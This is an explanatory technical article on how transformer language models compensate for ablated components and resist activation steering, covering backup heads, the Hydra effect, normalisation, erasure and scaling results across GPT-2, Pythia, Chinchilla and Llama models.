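# How reasoning models recover from ablation and activation steering

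## Ablation, steering and the kinds of recovery

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability, and steered its activations towards the concept of body positions while it answered. The model began by talking about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went on to explain probability, although the steering continued at every token.

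Recovery, in the broad sense, is any return towards a model's undisturbed behaviour after someone interferes with its internals. Researchers mostly interfere through ablation or steering. Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative, usually to find out what the component does. Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word), usually to change what it writes. Recovery can make an ablated component look unimportant, because other components make up for its loss. It can also undo steering halfway through an answer, so that a vector meant to keep the model honest stops working.

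### How a transformer produces a token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same basic design; GPT-3 has 96 layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a widely used description of what happens next. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The running sum is called the residual stream. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its opposite, so late layers can use the combined output of all the earlier ones.

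Attention heads and MLPs do the writing. A head moves information between tokens. From each position's stream it computes a query, a key and a value; the match between the current token's query and the keys of earlier tokens sets a weight for each of them, and the head adds the weighted mix of their values to the current stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the stream after layer l is

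z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and m(l) the output of its MLP.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream by dividing the vector by a measure of its size, then multiplies the result by an "unembedding" matrix. This produces one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities, the model picks a token, and the computation starts again with that token added to the text. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass. Adding 0.5 to a single token's logit multiplies its odds against the rest of the vocabulary by about 1.65.

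Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is very nearly a sum too. If we hold the normalisation factor fixed, each head and each MLP adds a separate amount to each token's logit.

### What replaces an ablated component

Ablating an attention head means replacing its output with another vector, and the choice of vector matters. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses the head's output on a different, randomly chosen input.

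All of these remove what the head had computed about the current text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls this loss of information that later layers would have used "deletion". They can also cause "spoofing", the insertion of misleading information. A value from another sentence can make later layers process the current sentence as if it were that other one, or it can conflict with everything else in the stream and produce activations that never occurred in training.

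To measure spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that does the least harm and compared it with the standard ablation methods. They tested GPT-2 small on the simple task of working out which of two named people receives an object. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resample ablation and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. So on this task, most of the harm from the usual ablations came from the inserted value rather than the missing information. Any claim that a model did or did not recover from losing a head is therefore relative to the value that replaced the head's output.

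### Steering with a direction

Activation steering changes the stream by addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at some layer and token position, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) obtained v from a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They recorded the model's activations on each prompt at one layer and subtracted one set from the other. A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

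A direction computed from one pair of prompts is noisy, so researchers usually average over many pairs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) took multiple-choice questions and appended either the answer that shows a behaviour, such as flattering the user, or the answer that shows its opposite. They used the mean difference in activations between the two versions, over hundreds of questions, as v. Because both versions contain the same question, most of the activation unrelated to the behaviour cancels out.

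McKenzie and colleagues took their directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks activations into a large number of rarely active parts, or latents. Each latent has a direction in the stream, and researchers boost the latent by adding a multiple of that direction. An SAE therefore gives them a ready-made set of concepts to inject. However, software labels the latents after the fact, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that many of these labels are unreliable. The averaging method avoids this problem because a difference of means gets its interpretation from the examples used to compute it.

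Whatever the source of v, experimenters have to choose the multiplier α. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text, so they kept to a moderate range. Experimenters also need a run to compare against. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes adding αv at layer 40 at every token position while the model always chooses its most probable token, so only α can account for a difference from the run at α = 0.

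### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Removing an important attention head should reduce the model's performance. There are two ways to measure this reduction, and self-repair is the difference between the two measurements.

McGrath and colleagues take their definitions from causal inference. The total effect of altering a component is the change in the output when every later component can respond. The direct effect is the change in the output when all other components keep their values from the undisturbed run. For a head and a particular next token, the direct effect is the amount that the head's own output adds to the token's logit through the sum, excluding any effect the head has through later layers.

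One would naively expect the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, since later components lose an input as well. Often it is smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the discrepancy as

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit when the head is gone, and Δdirect effect is the change in the head's own contribution.

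Take their example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Resample ablation replaces its output with one from unrelated text, which has on average almost no direct effect on this token, so Δdirect effect is about −0.5. If nothing downstream reacted, the logit would fall by 0.5. It actually falls by 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that later parts of the network made up three fifths of the loss. (When a later attention layer does this by contributing more than before, the name is the Hydra effect.)

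Self-repair can be negative. If the logit had fallen by 0.7, self-repair would be −0.2, meaning that later components did worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda prefer to call this downstream breakage. Self-repair can also exceed the head's original contribution, and the model then does better on that token after the ablation than before. The formula measures only the net downstream effect, which includes spoofing, where the replacement value confuses later layers. Spoofing pushes Δlogit down and can hide repair that happens at the same time.

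### One forward pass, or many tokens

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, before the model emits a token. Only the parts of the network after the ablated component can compensate for it, and very little comes after a head in the last layer. The restart in the probability answer happened over many forward passes, with the model's own sentences as part of the input. These should be treated as separate mechanisms, rather than fast and slow versions of one, because they have different parts of the network available to them. A model could be good at one and poor at the other.

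An intervention can matter many tokens later only if something carries its influence forward, most obviously the text. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80. Within one pass, that cannot affect layers 1 to 32. But once the model has written an off-topic word, that word is input to the next pass, starting at the first layer, and would be even if the steering had stopped. Text can also carry a recovery forward, because a written "wait" becomes input too. Researchers can isolate the text's influence with a prefill, in which they paste the disturbed text into a fresh run of the unsteered model and let it continue from there.

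Steering can also affect later tokens through stored keys and values, which are less visible than the text. Models store the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them at every step, and read the stored copies when processing later tokens. If steering altered the residual stream at token 50, the altered keys and values for that token are still there at token 5,000, unless the system has discarded them. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) used this deliberately in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*. To make small models reason step by step, they edited the cached states once, at one position at the end of the prompt, before the model generated anything. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. The benefit was uneven, but an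 edit to stored states clearly can influence a later answer. From the second generated token on, the text may have changed too, so the effect can pass through both the text and the stored states.

*Beyond the Opening* (2026) comes closer to separating them. The experiment replaced only the first token of a partial chain of thought, kept every word after it, and had the model continue. The length of the remaining reasoning still changed substantially, in the direction typical of the new first token. The words in between were identical, so they cannot have transmitted the difference by themselves. Later positions must have picked it up from the stored states, either those of the first token or those of the unchanged words, which the model had computed with a different first token in context.

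The remaining carrier, continued steering by the experimenter, is the simplest. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector at every position after the prompt, and McKenzie and colleagues at every generated token. Belitsky and colleagues argue that these repeated additions can compound, since each new step uses states already changed by steering and is then steered again.

The meaning of "recovery" therefore depends on whether the intervention happens once or continues. Turner and colleagues added their vector at only some token positions, and the cache edit happened once. If a model returns to normal after that, the influence may just have faded among thousands of newer tokens, without any corrective process. Continuing steering does not fade, so a model that returns to its task must be producing something that outweighs steering as strong as it was at the start. The term "steering resistance"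 refers to this case. A continuing intervention is a harder test of the model but a messier experiment, because text, cached states and fresh steering all act at once.

### Recovery and insensitivity

A model that behaves normally under an intervention may have recovered from it, or the intervention may have had little effect to begin with. Within a forward pass, the self-repair formula distinguishes these cases. For example, if ablating a head leaves the logit unchanged, later components replaced all of the head's direct effect if that effect was 0.5, but there was no direct contribution to repair if it was zero.

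Steering has no such formula, and the experimenter has to show separately that it disrupted the model. McKenzie and colleagues report that weak boosts had little effect and strong ones produced incoherent text. They therefore tuned the strength for each latent until the model's first attempts at an answer averaged 30 out of 100, compared with around 90 without steering. A later improvement counts as recovery only if steering first caused a drop like this.

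A failed intervention can be mistaken for recovery because the researcher may have good reason to expect it to work. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) examines models that do part of their reasoning in "continuous thoughts", vectors that the model passes on to itself without turning them into words. Information about the task could be read from those vectors, but steering them along task-related directions barely changed the text that followed. The proposed explanation is that the effect transfers poorly when the model switches from vectors to language. Someone who looked only at the final text might wrongly report that the model was robust and self-correcting, even though there was little change in the text to correct.

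### Why long reasoning changes the problem

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a prominent early example from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the main ingredient as reinforcement learning on hard questions with a reliable verifier. This training strengthens whatever led to answers that pass the check. Habits such as checking a result and reconsidering an approach emerged during training, and the model came to spend more tokens on harder tasks. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases like "wait" or "alternatively" often mark the reconsideration. Reasoning models also write "wait" when nobody is steering them, so in a steering experiment the word is evidence of a response to the steering only if it appears more often, or in different places, than in an undisturbed run.

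Reasoning chains have become very long, which gives a steered model more chances to recover. In *OEIS-Equiv* (2026), a test in which models must prove that pieces of code are equivalent, open-weight models at their highest effort setting wrote a median of 60,800 to 114,000 tokens per attempt, depending on the model. If a steered model had a hypothetical one in 10,000 chance at each token of breaking off and returning to its task, it would do so in about 5% of 500-token answers, but almost certainly at least once over 60,000 tokens. Real chances are not constant or independent from token to token, so these figures indicate only the direction of the effect.

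A long output also gives a model more chances to go wrong. A model that has returned to its task has tens of thousands more tokens in which it could leave again, and continuing steering pushes on it at every one. Drift, a gradual movement away from the task with no visible break, carries forward in the same ways as recovery, because each slightly off-topic sentence becomes input for the next. Models also don't necessarily use the extra tokens well. *OEIS-Equiv* includes 21 tasks that a one-line proof script can settle. The models still wrote a median of 36,700 to 71,000 tokens on these, and most of the 21 were not proved by any model.

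## Experiments that remove components within a single forward pass

The best-studied case of self-repair is in GPT-2 Small, on a very simple task called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how the model completes a sentence that first mentions Mary and John going to a shop and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the model's margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Over 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

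### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues traced most of the behaviour to a circuit (a subset of components that carries out a task) of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use that information to divert attention from the repeated name. Three "name movers" near the end of the network then attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. To find the name movers, the researchers replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names, and looked for the largest falls in the margin.

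They then ablated all three name movers at once, using mean ablation, and the margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search on the damaged model, they found other heads that now raised the logit of the correct name. They labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". These heads behave differently from one another in the undamaged model. Four act much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, one favours the repeated name, and the last seems to track the subjects of clauses.

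In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how one group of heads takes over from the other. On their prompts, the margin was 2.57 before ablation. Zero-ablating the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, to 2.29, although these heads had been adding 2.52 directly. By the self-repair formula, the rest of the network supplied −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, or 89% of the lost direct contribution.

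Backup heads taking over is the best-known repair mechanism, but the eight backups account for only about half of the repair here. Their combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77, a net push against the correct name, to +0.39. Part of this second increase probably comes from two heads that normally push the correct name down and push less once the name movers are removed.

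Ablating the eight backups alone cost 0.30. Ablating them together with the name movers cost 1.30, about twice the 0.67 that one gets by adding up the effects of removing the eleven heads one at a time. Someone who tested each head separately would therefore have underestimated the whole group. (Even with all eleven gone, about half of the margin survived.)

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network at each step. This encourages the model to learn to work with parts missing.

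### Whole attention layers

McGrath and colleagues were able to check this guess, because they had a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that had never seen dropout in training. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, each of which names a subject and a relation and stops before the answer, for instance "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The procedure was as follows:

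1. Run the model on a prompt and record how much each layer adds directly to the logit of the model's top token.
2. Run it again, but replace the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on a different prompt. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they drew on 15 alternative prompts.
3. Record the direct effects of all later layers in the damaged run, and subtract their values from the undisturbed run.
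4. Add up these changes to get the total compensation, and compare it, prompt by prompt, with the direct effect that the ablated layer had lost.

The model repaired itself even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it could still have contributed to it in GPT-2. In one example, ablating the attention layer at layer 18 made the attention layer at layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Several MLP layers that had been pushing the top token down also pushed it down less.

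At middle layers, where the response was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The study also found that compensation explained 92% of the variance at layer 23 of 32, but this figure describes how closely compensation followed the loss from prompt to prompt, not how much of the loss was restored. A model that restored exactly a tenth of every loss would score 100% on that measure. The slope of the line relating compensation to loss gives the amount restored. It was below one for every layer past 13, so on average later layers restored only part of the loss.

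By layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLPs subtracting less (erasure weakening), so the 92% also doesn't mainly measure the Hydra effect. Attention played the larger part in the response to damage at earlier layers.

Compensation and direct effect were poorly correlated at both ends of the network. Ablating an early layer did a lot of damage, but early layers add almost nothing directly to the final logit, so this method has almost no direct loss to measure compensation against. The last layers have direct effects, but few layers come after them to compensate.

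### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is drastic, and fact-completion prompts are a narrow sample of language. Rushing and Nanda addressed both problems by ablating one head at a time in the open model Pythia-1B, on a million tokens from The Pile, the model's training data. They also ran versions of the experiment on other model families, including GPT-2 and Llama. A typical head makes a large direct contribution on only a few tokens, so they compared models on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct contribution was largest.

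Many heads in the later layers of every model family showed self-repair. The repair was usually partial, so the logit of the correct token still fell on average. Some repair appeared even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention or MLP layer follows the ablated head, so only the final normalisation step could have caused it.

The amount restored varies widely around these averages. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for several heads in Pythia-410M. For the same head, later components could restore almost nothing on one token and more than the head's whole contribution on another. One head had large direct effects, but their size had no clear relation to the loss when the head was removed. They concluded that a rule like "late heads are 70% repaired" is false. They were also wary of percentages, since dividing by a small direct effect produces absurd values. The 89%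 for the IOI name movers and the 70% for Chinchilla's middle layers are therefore best read as results for particular prompts and components.

Some heads may not be repaired at all. Rushing and Nanda informally observed this with previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, and induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. They also found that the IOI backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, so "backup" describes only what they do on one kind of sentence.

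Rushing and Nanda are not very worried that self-repair will mislead people who use ablation to find circuits. A few heads matter far more than the rest on any given task, and a head with a hundred times the usual effect will still stand out if repair hides two thirds of that effect. Borderline heads are more likely to be wrongly included or left out. This argument seems right for the heads that contribute to the task in the intact model, but it doesn't cover backups, which may have no visible effect until another component is removed.

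### Finding dormant backups

Gong and colleagues propose a method for that case, called conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a set S of primary heads, such as the three name movers. For every other head u, the method compares the effect of ablating u while S is working with the effect of ablating u after S has gone. If z stands for the model's logits, with a subscript for whatever has been ablated, the two effects are

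δ(u) = z − z₍u₎

δ(u | S) = z₍S₎ − z₍S and u₎

and the score is the growth in size from one to the other:

score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)]

E measures the size of a change in logits as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the undisturbed run and averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally counts as zero, which is sensible because it doesn't affect the probabilities. Computing E doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A head that matters equally with and without S scores zero, however important it is, and a high score means that the head became more important when S was removed.

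They use a toy model to show why tests on the intact network can fail. Suppose the output needs a contribution w, which comes from the primary heads if they work and from a backup b if they don't:

logits = base + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w

Here q is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and b is the backup's activation, which equals 1 unless someone ablates it. When q = 0, the backup supplies all of w, so ablating it removes all of w. When q = 1, the backup's activation is multiplied by zero, so neither ablating the backup nor nudging its activation has any effect. No score built from a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can therefore distinguish this backup from a head with no connection to the task.

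The eight backups in GPT-2 Small are documented, so rankings can be checked against them. Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and computed the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head (0.5 for guessing). Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. On the intact model, the best standard attribution method, a gradient-based estimate of each head's importance, reached 0.665, and single-head ablation reached 0.603. Measuring importance only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so most of conditional co-ablation's gain over single-head ablation comes from the subtraction.

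The ranking is weaker at the very top, where only four of the eight backups are in the first eight places. The toy argument also applies fully only to a perfectly dormant backup, and GPT-2's backups are not perfectly dormant. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks that of the name movers in the intact model gave an AUC of 0.93. These backups can therefore be detected before any ablation, but not from what standard attribution methods measure.

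The backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, rather than to any sufficiently damaging ablation. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the output. With these trios as S, the AUC averaged about 0.40. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result in a vision model that is only partly a transformer. Compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed, and equally large disturbances unrelated to that computation did not reproduce it.

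Agreement with the old labels doesn't prove that the selected heads carry out the repair. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then froze the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the undisturbed run, so they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation between runs.

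The same heads also help to complete the circuit. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it responds to ablations as the full model does. Their own 26-head circuit, which included backups, failed the hardest version of this test. A search for combinations of ablations that expose differences found cases where the circuit and model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. Gong and colleagues used a milder version, in which they removed only the name movers and compared the resulting fall in the full model with the fall in the circuit running alone. The gap between the two falls was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.24 when they added their eight top-ranked heads, and 0.50 when they added random heads instead.

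However, a circuit can evidently match the size of the model's response while using the wrong parts, so a small gap is weaker evidence than it seems. Ranking heads only by their importance after the removal produced the smallest gap, 0.18, but only one of the eight heads selected was a documented backup.

There are no documented backups to check against outside GPT-2. Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models read random tokens that repeat, and the researchers ablated the four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by each method. In all eight models, ablating the ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than ablating ten random ones, by factors from 1.9 to 22.5. But the average factor was 6.9 for the gradient-based method that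 did badly on GPT-2, and 6.7 for conditional co-ablation. Removing heads that were already important before the induction heads were ablated also does damage, so this experiment cannot show that the chosen heads are backups.

A separate test in GPT-2 Small came closer to measuring repair. The researchers removed a primary set of heads, then froze the output of each candidate head and recorded the further loss. The scores agreed in direction with these losses in 11 of 12 cases, covering four kinds of primary head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Conditional co-ablation is a clear advance for the IOI circuit, but the evidence that it finds backups in general is much weaker.

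### Does repair weaken as models grow?

GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, which leaves open whether bigger models also repair themselves. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They again used the IOI task and zero-ablated heads that retrieve the correct name. Removing the same number of heads damages some models more than others, so they adjusted each ablation to remove a similar direct contribution, roughly 0.8 logits.

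| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | Share restored | Fall with backup heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 |

A negative fall means that the margin rose. The three smaller models more than made up for the loss, while the two largest recovered about a third of it. Results were similar at a slightly smaller loss of 0.5 logits, where the 410M model recovered the full loss and about 0.38 logits of it reached the output in the 12B model.

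The last column suggests that the larger models still respond to the damage. When Gupta and colleagues froze selected backup heads in the 12B model at their undisturbed outputs, the margin fell by 0.88 instead of 0.58. Yet the net change in the direct contributions of all the remaining attention heads, apart from two that suppress the correct name, was only 0.07. They suggest that the response in large models may be spread over many heads, some of which have opposing effects. Covering 90% of the positive response took 34 heads in the 12B model and one in the 1B model. Freezing heads also affects later layers, which is presumably why the fall at 2.8B exceeded the contribution removed.

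Milder damage than ablation produced a similar trend. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of the retrieval heads to 4 bits, a crude version of what engineers do to make models cheaper to run. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the 410M model to 91% in the 12B model, though it fell at some sizes in between. It also rose overall in OPT, a second model family.

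The Chinchilla model of McGrath and colleagues is about the same size as Pythia-6.9B but restored about 70% at its middle layers, more than twice as much as Pythia-6.9B, so it would be premature to conclude that large models don't repair themselves. The two experiments differ in task, in what they removed (whole layers or chosen heads) and in what they put in its place. Zero ablation did the most spurious damage in Li and Janson's comparison, and such damage can hide repair. The Pythia results do show that repair on a fixed task can change a lot with model size, so a percentage from GPT-2 Small is a poor guide to models a hundred times larger.

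### Neurons and features

Heads and layers are convenient units to study, but a single head may do several unrelated things. McGrath and colleagues left open whether there is also a Hydra effect for features. Ablating a layer removes both its direct effect on the logits and the information that later layers would have used. Compensation might restore the effect on the logits without recovering that information.

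*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studies components below the level of heads, namely individual neurons and directions read off from the weights. The researchers asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in measured steps rather than deleting the neurons, going from the value on a true statement towards the value on a matching false one, or the reverse. At each step they measured how much various later neurons and directions contributed to the right verdict.

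Of 81 such directions, 68 responded in proportion to the size of the step. In 52 of them the response opposed the change, which is compensation, and in the other 16 it added to the damage. The ratio may not hold for other directions, because Ahmad and colleagues chose these 81 for writing words related to truth and falsity. Still, compensation does occur among units much smaller than a head, and in more recent models than GPT-2.

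The graded design also shows that ordinary ablation gives the experimenter no control over how much of a signal is removed. Setting a neuron to zero might remove half of its signal about truth on one prompt and reverse the signal on another, depending on where zero lies relative to the neuron's normal values. This variation could explain some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair, although Ahmad and colleagues tested only one kind of question. Gong and colleagues also found a graded response in GPT-2 Small. As they scaled down the name movers in steps of a quarter, the output of the backup heads grew by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%, with no sudden jump at full ablation. Ahmad and colleagues take such steady responses to mean that the compensating parts were opposing the signal all along.

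These experiments don't quite settle whether a lost feature comes back. Ahmad and colleagues measured contributions to the verdict, which are still effects on the output. Showing that a feature had come back would require finding the missing information later in the damaged model's residual stream and showing that other layers use it.

### One next token at a time

Every experiment in this section scores a model's predictions of a single next token, given text that the researchers supplied. Most of the models predate reasoning models. The instruction-tuned models in the study by Ahmad and colleagues had to give their verdict immediately after the word "Answer:", without writing out any reasoning first.

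In a chain of thought, the repair that these experiments measure would happen afresh at each token, and so would any damage left unrepaired. The IOI margin, for example, fell from 2.57 to 2.29. A model with exactly these margins, sampling between the two names according to its probabilities, would choose the wrong one about 7% of the time before the ablation and about 9% of the time after it. That difference is small for one word, but over thousands of words that depend on the ablated heads it would produce many extra mistakes. The model might correct such a mistake a sentence later or build on it, but either would happen in later forward passes, which these experiments don't measure.

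## Why later layers compensate

Ablation leaves a model's weights unchanged, so each later layer computes the same function as before on a different input. Self-repair must therefore come from something those layers already do when nothing is missing. Researchers have proposed several causes. Some are mechanisms and others are reasons training might produce a mechanism, so more than one can be right.

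### Normalisation

The simplest cause involves no attention head or MLP. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the length of the stream vector. An ablation usually shortens this vector. The model then divides by a smaller factor, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head whose output goes straight to the final stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

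Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·Δdirect effect

The first term is the amount that the factor S/S′ adds to the original logit. The second is the head's lost contribution, multiplied by the same factor. If S/S′ is 1.02, the original logit is 15, and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, then the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

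The vector gets shorter because components that raise the same token's logit tend to write in similar directions. Removing one of them shortens the sum, and a replacement from unrelated text points in a different direction, so it doesn't restore the lost length. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the tokens where its direct effect was largest. S/S′ was above one for 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been increasing it.

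This kind of repair helps less than it appears to, because rescaling multiplies every logit. If the runner-up in the example had a logit of 12 and lost nothing directly, rescaling would raise it by 0.24, and the correct token's lead would shrink from 3 to 2.55. Normalisation would then have restored more than half of the lost logit but only a tenth of the lost lead, and the probabilities depend on the lead. Rescaling alone cannot change which token comes first.

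Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. They computed the share separately for each of the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, and clipped each value to between 0 and 100%. Without these steps the averages were too extreme to interpret. They note that, because of the clipping, the figure could also mean that normalisation more than made up for the head's direct effect on about 30% of tokens. They offer it as a sign that the effect is real, not as a precise measurement.

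Gong and colleagues removed this cause in GPT-2 Small by holding S at its undisturbed value while they ablated the name movers. The backup name movers still grew in importance by about 80% as much as they did when S could change. Normalisation therefore explains only part of the best-known case of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was a purposeful mechanism, then found that part of it was a side effect of the division in normalisation. They warn that other apparent repairs may also be side effects, because ablation can put a model into internal states that no input would produce and that training did not prepare it for. They advise experimenters to avoid zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most, or to freeze the normalisation factor.

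### Erasure

Suppose one component adds x to a logit, and a later component reads that output and subtracts 0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. Ablating the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. The self-repair formula counts the difference, 0.7x, as repair, although the later component now does less than before. If both components instead respond to something earlier in the network, the subtraction continues after the ablation and the logit falls by the full x.

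McGrath and colleagues found erasure in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and took the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most. On each of these tokens, the neuron with the largest repair had usually suppressed the correct token and suppressed it less after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole almost always promoted the token. When they ablated a late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

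Measuring each neuron's repair and then picking the neurons with the largest makes the repair look more concentrated than it is. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the layer changed a little, in directions that largely cancelled out, so the combined repair from the top few can exceed the layer's total. The top neurons also varied from text to text, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

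Attention heads can also erase. Rushing and Nanda build on work by Callum McDougall and colleagues, who described copy suppression heads. These heads lower the logit of a token that the model is already predicting. One of them, in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, is one of the heads that lower the correct name's logit in the IOI task. When researchers ablate the heads that predicted the name, this head has less to suppress, so it lowers the logit less.

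Erasure is also common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Unrelated vectors of the size used in Llama 3.1 8B (4,096 entries) would almost never reach −0.1. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

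Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's output up or down to test whether it causes the next layer's opposition. The opposition grew and shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer's contribution could reverse and point partly in the direction of the removed output, most strongly in early layers. They caution that this reversal occurs in an extreme, unnatural state and may have a separate cause. Opposition between neighbouring layers is also absent from GPT-2, where self-repair is best documented, so it cannot be the general explanation.

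When a component stops subtracting, its contribution only rises to zero, so erasure also cannot explain why backup name movers roughly tripled a contribution that was already positive, or why an attention layer in the Chinchilla model contributed much more after an earlier one was removed.

### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda suggest a broader reason, the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that the residual stream at each layer contains a provisional prediction of the next token, and that many components reduce whatever error remains. In the IOI task, an early component would write a signal that the sentence needs a name. The first head able to supply the name would do so and also write a signal that the name has been supplied. If that head were removed, the first signal would still be there, and a later head with the same ability would respond to it.

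Iterative inference can produce compensation. Suppose a late layer adds half of the gap between the current logit and a target of 10. If the earlier layers have reached 8, the late layer adds 1. If an ablation lowers that 8 to 6, the late layer adds 2, and the extra 1 restores half of the loss. In both cases the layer adds 5 minus half of the current logit. The subtracted half acts like erasure, but the layer's total contribution can still be positive and can grow. Iterative inference and erasure are therefore compatible explanations, because a layer that corrects a fixed share of the remaining error also subtracts a fixed share of what earlier layers wrote.

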